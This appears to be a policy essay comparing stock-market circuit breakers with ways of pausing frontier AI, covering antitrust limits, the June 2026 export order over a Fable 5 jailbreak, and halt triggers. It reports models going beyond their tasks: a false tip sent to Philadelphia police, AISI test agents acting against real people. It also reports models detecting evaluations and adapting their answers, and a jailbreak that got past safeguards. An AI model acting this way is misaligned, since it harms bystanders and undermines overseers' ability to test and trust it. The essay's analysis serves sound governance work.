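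A developer might try to split a large training run among many small groups of chips. To make this harder, the treaty limits the memory of unmonitored groups and treats chips as one group if fast connections link them. No country has tried to enforce such limits. Secret research on algorithms would be even harder to detect, because it can need far fewer chips. To detect it, the MIRI researchers rely on the small number of people with the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview these people and protect those who reported violations.

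Chip monitoring would do little to enforce Amodei's waiting period, because a company breaking the rule would be running a permitted model on permitted chips. To catch it, somebody would have to see what the company's staff and agents were asking the model to do. Embedded evaluators could do this, but the method is new. Anthropic has begun working with them, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, encourages other companies to take similar steps.

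Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a good argument against relying on evaluators who work at a company by invitation, but it is weaker against the November plan, which would legally require companies to admit evaluators and allow the government to block a model.

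Countries have solved difficult verification problems before. Favaro and Clark give the example of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. But they say such arrangements took decades to build, and they do not think AI developers have that long.

### Why competition law gets in the way

Even if developers could verify a pause, American law might forbid them to agree to one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main competition statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, under what lawyers call the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. A pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising not to develop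 or sell their next products.

Felstead applies this to Alaga and Schuett's versions of coordinated pausing. A company that pauses on its own is fairly safe because it has made no agreement. A contract between developers is much riskier. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output. A pause needs firm commitments, notifications, checks and penalties to work, but all of these help to prove that an agreement exists.

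A safety argument might not persuade a court even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because the possible harms are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the industry. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

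*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes making room for safety cooperation without giving up the core principles of competition law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidelines on when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause. Felstead argues in the later article that the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at certain levels of capability. Companies that obeyed it would plainly not be conspiring. Stock exchanges also compete with one another, and they halt trading together under SEC-approved rules.

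### Whether the rules would protect the leading companies

Some critics suspect that the companies are using safety as an excuse. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published in the conservative outlet The Patriot Post, includes a demand that the companies stop pretending they need the law suspended so they can "form a cartel".

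David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Regulatory capture is when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them, often to keep out competitors. Sacks had already asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue over harmful products, than on government approval of models. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

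Sacks is right that a company can slow down without permission. But if it does so alone, its competitors can overtake it, and if it agrees with them to slow down, it may break the law. Liability gives a company a reason to avoid harms it would have to pay for, but much less reason to avoid a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

The companies' motives are a fair concern. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Large companies can also afford risk assessments and audits more easily than small ones.

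A waiting period could help the leader or hurt it, depending on how the law defined a "significantly" more capable model. If the law compared each new model with the same company's previous one, every company would wait and the leader would probably stay ahead. If it compared new models with the best from any company, the leader would wait while the others caught up. The wording that Lifland quotes from Amodei's essay could mean either.

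Other parts of the plan fit the charge of capture less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. Amodei also says companies should remain liable for harm caused by their own carelessness, even if they followed the safety rules. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would more likely ask for one lenient national rule and protection from lawsuits.

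These terms do not settle who would write the details. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) argues that the government should regulate AI but should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A regulator would then need its own staff able to evaluate frontier models, and would have to compete with the AI companies to hire them.

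## Restrictions aimed at one developer, model or country

The closest AI has come to a single-stock halt was in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models for almost three weeks while other companies' models stayed on the market.

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, and that model is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organisations that use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Fable 5 was the public version, with stronger safeguards. Anthropic had warned that without them Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest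 AI models over security risks*, 2026).

### From a phone call to an order

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

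The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks said officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* describes about 24 hours of attempts to persuade the company to take the model down voluntarily. But in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. The source also said Anthropic had notified the government several times before the release and nobody had objected.

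The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

Some officials may have wanted an order before Amazon found anything. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House did not raise Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

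Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's assessment of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

### How a ban on foreign users stopped everyone

Formally, the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, whether that person was abroad or in the United States. It did not mention American citizens.

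But the restriction took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Suppose two programmers at the same firm in Chicago use Fable 5, and one of them is a Canadian on a work visa. Anthropic could not tell from their accounts which one it had to cut off. A mistake could bring criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic cut off everyone.

An order based on location would have been easier to comply with. Anthropic already blocked access from inside China, for example. Such an order would have kept out fewer of the people officials were worried about, because users can disguise their location, but most customers could have kept their access.

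The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such controls could keep some of the researchers needed to fix the problem away from the model. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order ended that within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

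Exchanges don't have this problem, because a single-stock halt applies to everyone trading the stock and nobody has to identify them.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

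Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked only what people defending their own systems would ask, and that the government's response "seems way out of line". Sacks considered the jailbreak serious by definition because he thought it could let people operate a cyberweapon.

These tests show that the results in Amazon's report were unremarkable. They do not completely rule out that the same technique could have produced something worse from Fable 5, which has Mythos's abilities underneath its safeguards. Anthropic says it did not, and that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The public evidence favours Anthropic's account, although the company itself provided most of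 it.

The company then proposed a common way to score jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Jailbreaks would be scored on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they take to use, and how easily people can find them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the other two, because it was essentially a request for the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The proposal did not specify how to combine the four scores or what result would justify withdrawing a model.

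### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

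The department imposed the requirement through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that takes effect without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never before used one to control access to an AI model.

The legal difficulty is that Fable 5 never leaves Anthropic's servers, and customers only send prompts and receive answers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

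The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rule against releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make an answer from Fable an export.

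Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal authority plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This would justify controlling those particular answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, by contrast, told Herrera and Nolan that the legal authority was on "very shaky legal ground". The letter's scope is also hard to defend, because it covered foreigners from everywhere, while one of its two legal bases concerns military intelligence in a few named countries.

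No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It dropped the case once access returned, according to a notice from its lawyers (Spencer Fane, 2026, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). A short halt can end before a judge rules on it. The Supreme Court still heard *SEC v. Sloan* after the suspensions in that case had ended, because the SEC could impose such suspensions again and escape review each time.

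### How the order ended

Nobody had set a condition for ending the order, and officials gave several. Sacks said the administration would lift it once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Another official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think such safeguards are impossible for any current model, so this condition would have made the halt permanent.

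On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff, and for its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He removed the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

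By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. In his letter, Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

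In a separate list, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and a significant amount of compute for testing and research. The government had acted because of one jailbreak, and it gained much more influence over how the company releases models.

If the SEC had suspended a stock on the same evening, the suspension would have expired after 10 business days, on 29 June. The order against Anthropic lasted only a day longer, but it had no expiry date, so Anthropic had to negotiate to have it lifted.

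### Chip exports as a restriction on a country

Restrictions on a country usually last much longer. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Officials described the policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies while other trade continues. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) says the 2022 rules drew "remarkably little media attention" because few people outside the field were following AI.

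The first rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip for the Chinese market. It kept the A100's computing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limit on data speed and based the rule on computing power and computing power per unit of chip area. Companies can tell from a published limit what they may sell, but also how to design around it.

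Private letters leave less room for that, but companies cannot plan for them. In April 2025 the department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for China under the existing rules. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion. Three months later the government said it would grant the licences.

The Biden administration's broader AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have capped chip exports country by country and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, saying it had "stifled American innovation".

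Chip controls are easier to apply than the order against Anthropic because a few companies sell the chips and each sale involves a physical product. But they do not stop any particular model, so they would be little use against a dangerous one that already exists. Chinese developers can keep training on the chips they already have, including any they stockpiled or bought from smugglers. The controls work over several years by making it harder for a country to expand its compute.

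### Withdrawing a model from the European market

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model.

The Act applies its strictest duties to models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. A panel of independent scientists can warn the Commission about such a model, and the Commission can then test it or appoint experts to do so. Before ordering anything, the Commission can discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer offers to fix it, the Commission can make that promise binding and leave the model on the market. A company that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

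The Commission could not have used this power against Fable 5 in June, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The process gives a company a fairer chance to respond than Anthropic had, but it would probably take weeks or months. Because the power depends on where a model is for sale rather than on who its users are, a company could probably obey without cutting off customers elsewhere, but the Commission cannot use it to stop anyone from training a model in California.

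### The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label

Earlier in 2026, the US government had restricted Anthropic in another way, because of a contract dispute rather than any claim that a model was dangerous to the public. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they could not agree, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

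The label bars the armed forces from using Anthropic's models and defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The government had never applied it to an American business before. Ordinary customers could keep using the models, and Anthropic could keep training them. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and Rozenshtein calls it "legally dubious". Meanwhile, according to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency to use Mythos in cyber operations.

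The label shows that a power to restrict one supplier can also be a bargaining tool. It also made the June order look suspicious. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from it. Sacks insisted that the two disputes were unrelated. Outsiders could not check this because the letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the danger.

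### Halts that a company imposes on itself

Anthropic has also stopped some of its own work. Besides the postponed training run and the 14-day waiting period, in October 2026 it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The company explained in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In July, one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders.

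This was the narrowest of Anthropic's halts. It removed the connection that let the models reach real websites during tests, while training and sales continued. A company knows its own systems well enough to restrict them this precisely, just as a company about to announce a merger knows before the exchange does that trading in its shares should stop. But it can only act on problems it notices. The Philadelphia police complained that they did not hear about the false tip for two months.

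A company also has reason to keep its own delays short, because its competitors carry on working. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

### What targeting has going for it

Jassy raised the jailbreak on a Thursday, and the June order had both models offline by Friday night. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case that, if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious choice is to cut off access first and argue about the technical details later. The government needed no new law, treaty or agreement from Anthropic's competitors, whereas nobody has yet managed to start a uniform pause.

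Stopping one company is also less disruptive. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available, so most customers could switch to something slightly weaker. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic was criticizing the standard, but its warning also shows how much more disruptive a uniform halt would have been.

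The order still affected other companies. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite optimal. One person familiar with the June order told Axios that it had created "a de-facto licensing regime". Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the government had tools to limit a model's spread if its developer did not share it voluntarily before release. This may have made other developers more careful without affecting their existing products. They also had to guess what the rule was, because nobody had written it down.

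The order took finished models away from customers, but it did not address the risk of recursive self-improvement, because Anthropic's American employees could still use Mythos 5 to build its successor. Chatham House points out that restricting models just before release does not slow development at the frontier.

### Who gets targeted, and why

On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions about the order (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard. An administration official had already told Axios that no other model was as capable as Mythos. That may be a good reason to watch Mythos more closely, but it does not explain why the government acted over a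 jailbreak whose results weaker models could match and left those models alone.

The government could avoid much of this doubt by publishing a standard first. Amodei had called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" days before the order. In the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, criticised the government for making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

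A system that depends on private contacts also invites lobbying. Jassy could raise the matter quickly because he already had a call with the White House, while researchers at a small security firm would have struggled to get the same hearing. Amazon had little obvious reason to hurt a company in which it had invested billions, and people who find a serious flaw should report it. But at least five other companies called officials too. An order like this can send a company's customers to its competitors, so more executives will call officials if doing so can help take a competitor's best product off the market.

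Anthropic had also supplied much of the evidence against itself. It had told the public how well Mythos could hack, notified the government before the release, and given officials its list of Glasswing members. A developer that tested its model less or published less about it would have given officials fewer reasons to act.

The government's defenders say that Anthropic got into trouble because of how it responded. A Lawfare article argues that officials raised their concerns and the company "blew them off". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. If so, the order usefully encourages other developers to respond quickly. But a company that keeps quiet about a flaw may never have to respond. To remove the advantage of keeping quiet, the government would have to require every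 frontier developer to report serious flaws, and treat those that report and fix them more leniently than those that hide them.

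## What sets off a halt, and how often it is wrong

### The needless halt of 1997

On 27 October 1997 the Dow Jones fell 554 points, or 7.2%, and set off both market-wide halts then in force. The first stopped trading for half an hour. The second should have lasted an hour, but less than an hour of the trading day remained, so the market closed early. The next day the Dow rose 337 points.

Connault quotes a 1998 regulatory filing that recorded a consensus that the 1997 halt "was needless at best, and inappropriately halted trading". It happened because the exchanges had set the thresholds in points, which became stricter as share prices rose. In the 1987 crash the Dow lost 508 points, or 22.6% of its value. The 1997 fall was slightly larger in points but less than a third as large in percentage terms.

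The percentage thresholds adopted later were too high to trigger a halt in the 2010 flash crash, and Connault reports a consensus that a halt would have been better that day. Under today's first threshold of 7%, a fall as large as the one in 1997 could halt trading again, but only for 15 minutes.

The exchanges were too strict, then too lax, and then moved most of the way back. They could correct themselves because neither mistake was ruinous. It is also hard to prove that a halt was a mistake. The Dow's recovery the next day might mean there was never any danger, or that the overnight break helped. Critics could likewise call a successful AI pause needless, because the disaster it prevented would not have happened.

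### Halts that began with an error

Some false triggers are unrelated to where the threshold is set. On 24 January 2023, a staff error involving the New York Stock Exchange's backup system prevented opening auctions in many stocks. The opening auction sets a single price for the orders that build up overnight. Without it, shares in companies as large as Walmart and McDonald's swung wildly in the first minutes, and the price bands halted trading in many stocks. The exchange later cancelled more than 4,000 trades in about 250 stocks.

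On 3 June 2024 the central processor for NYSE-listed stocks published faulty price bands, which halted trading in about 40 of those stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares, worth more than $600,000 each, appeared to have fallen to $185.10. NYSE cancelled the Berkshire trades made at such prices.

In 2023 prices were disorderly, so the halts worked as intended even though no company had any bad news. In 2024 the price bands that triggered the halts were wrong. Both times the rest of the market stayed open, and cancelling trades undid much of the damage. If a faulty test stopped an AI developer for two months, the harm would be harder to undo because the company could not recover the lost time.

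### Measuring swings instead of falls

An exchange could also halt trading based on how widely prices swing, regardless of how far they have fallen. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) compares the two designs in a mathematical model. Investors in the model estimate the chance of a halt and trade on that estimate, which moves the price and so changes the chance of a halt. When the trigger is a fixed price, the market price tends to drift towards it and becomes more volatile as it gets close. A trigger based on volatility reduces these effects.

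Today's rule would halt a market that slid 7% over five hours with plenty of buyers all the way down, but not one that dropped 5% in ten minutes, recovered and dropped again. A volatility rule would probably do the opposite, and the second case looks more like the flash crash. But regulators would have to choose how many minutes to measure volatility over, and a different choice could give a different result. Lera and colleagues describe their design for a volatility rule as a first step, and their evidence comes from equations rather than from an exchange.

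The nearest equivalent in AI is a trigger based on the speed of progress, which has the same problem of choosing a measure. One candidate is pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. The testing organisation METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Progress on measures of capability has not sped up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why. A speed limit based on loss might therefore have stopped OpenAI this year, while one based on capability might not have.

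### Training compute

Existing laws use compute to decide which developers must follow safety rules, but none stops a developer for using too much. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same threshold for its reporting rules. The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

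The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations now misses many models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing Kaplan's post, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this figure includes post-training. A reply points out that "most" allows for the possibility that the strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more. The laws may therefore still cover Anthropic's most powerful models while missing others close behind them.

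Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying on the training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). OpenAI, whose models carried out that attack, afterwards asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

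The threshold has become less effective mainly because algorithms have improved. At the threefold yearly improvement that the MIRI researchers cite, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train when Biden signed his order would take fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ three years later.

The growth of reinforcement learning makes training compute a less reliable guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 used less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, yet it made the model much better at reasoning. Two models trained with the same total compute can therefore differ greatly in ability, depending on how their developers divided it between pretraining and reasoning training.

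Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. David Sacks objects that this would burden smaller developers and help richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he also called it about 100 times below the compute of leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷. He said this four days before Anthropic's disclosure. For most of this year's Claude models, the gap is less than tenfold. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two numbers. Sacks may still be right about small companies, but a law can exempt them by revenue.

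Even a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have missed DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A threshold low enough to catch every dangerous model would also catch many harmless ones. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommends using compute as a filter to select models for closer examination, and updating the threshold regularly. This seems right, since a regulator can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test.

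The backslashN post also raises a concern about treaties that depend on finding large groups of chips. About 12,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at full speed, and a real training run, which is less efficient, would need perhaps 30,000. That is far more than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored but far fewer than the largest data centres hold, so inspectors would have to watch medium-sized data centres as well as the largest ones.

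### Pretraining loss

Kaplan summarises a proposal by Jakub Pachocki for limits based partly on pretraining loss. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would account for better pretraining algorithms.

Kaplan tested the idea on older models, using a score that combines many capability tests. Faisal gives the figures for four of OpenAI's:

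| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, and most of the difference between them comes from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone might also encourage developers to pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe.

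The scores are not perfectly comparable because Anthropic ran the tests in different configurations, but a 22-point gap between models with the same loss is too large for the test settings alone to explain. Companies also measure loss on their own data, so a loss of 0.89 at OpenAI would mean something different at Anthropic. Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can get past safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

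### Capability tests

Testing what a model can do comes closest to measuring the danger itself. When Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023 that a failed test should stop other developers too, they knew of no tests for whether a model could exploit software flaws or help to develop weapons. Governments and companies now routinely test models for hacking ability. The tests have improved, but models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested.

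In one of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI has found that its newer models can also often detect when they are being tested. A model that detects a test may give the answers its evaluators expect (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026).

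The model may have behaved as usual even in the 96% of tests where it suspected it was being tested. To find out, evaluators need to compare its behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't, but they have few cases of the second kind. Any difference would probably make the model look safer than it is, so a missed trigger is more likely than a false alarm. Realistic test environments help, since a model can recognise a test from inconsistent data or tool responses.

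If failing a test can trigger a halt, companies also have a reason to test less. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns that blocking dangerous releases would discourage developers from running their models on tasks where the models might misbehave, such as hacking tests. Stock exchanges don't have this problem, because a company cannot hide its share price by not measuring it. An AI rule would have to require the tests, and someone other than the developer should run at least some of them.

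An AI limit could be set far enough below the dangerous level to leave time to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave other countries that time by restricting uranium enrichment so that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb. For AI, the margin would depend on how quickly a developer could get from the limit to the dangerous level, so it would have to grow as models became better at building their successors.

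### Serious incidents

An incident is harder to dispute than a test score as a reason for a halt. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while the tests ran, and a review of how it designed them. By 1 October it had made the changes and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

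This halt was well designed because AISI knew what had gone wrong, stopped only the activity that had caused it, and said in advance what would have to change before resuming it. The June order against Anthropic, by contrast, had no agreed condition for ending it. But AISI's decision was easier than a company's would be, because AISI was halting its own work and faced no competitors.

An incident trigger works well when the first incident is small and the next one would be similar, but it fails when the first incident is itself catastrophic. It also depends on someone noticing and reporting what happened, and it gives little information about a more capable model that nobody has used yet.

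### Official judgement

Officials can weigh evidence that no fixed measure captures, but reasonable people may weigh it differently. In June, the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether Amazon's jailbreak showed any unusual danger.

Lawmakers could narrow the argument by specifying how much harm justifies a halt. Anthropic tried this in a confidential draft bill that leaked in October. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

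The figures are harder to apply than a 7% fall in the S&P 500 because officials would have to estimate how many people a model will kill. Suppose they believe that a model has a 1 in 500 chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The average is 200 deaths, well above the limit of 50, but the most likely number is zero. Lawyers could argue for months about whether such a model "threatens" more than 50 deaths. To be usable, the law would also have to specify how likely the harm must be and who has to prove it.

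### Caps on research compute, or safety cases

Because no trigger is reliable enough, the AI Futures Project wants to limit how much compute companies use to make AI more capable now, rather than wait for a trigger. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how this would work. Companies would regularly disclose what they use their compute for, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research into new capabilities and 19% for serving customers. After the change, it uses 19% for capabilities research, 51% for serving customers, and a larger share than before for safety research.

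The main alternative is a safety case, a developer's argument that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company has to stop until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover makes several arguments against relying on this now:

- Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to use their own judgement, under heavy pressure to say yes.
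- Releasing a model is not the only danger. Someone could steal a company's algorithms and build a dangerous model elsewhere, and a safety case for one model does not deal with that.
- A promise to stop later is less believable than stopping now. A sudden halt at the brink would also leave little time to negotiate with other countries.
- Regulators could favour one company over another, because no clear standard says what a good safety case looks like.

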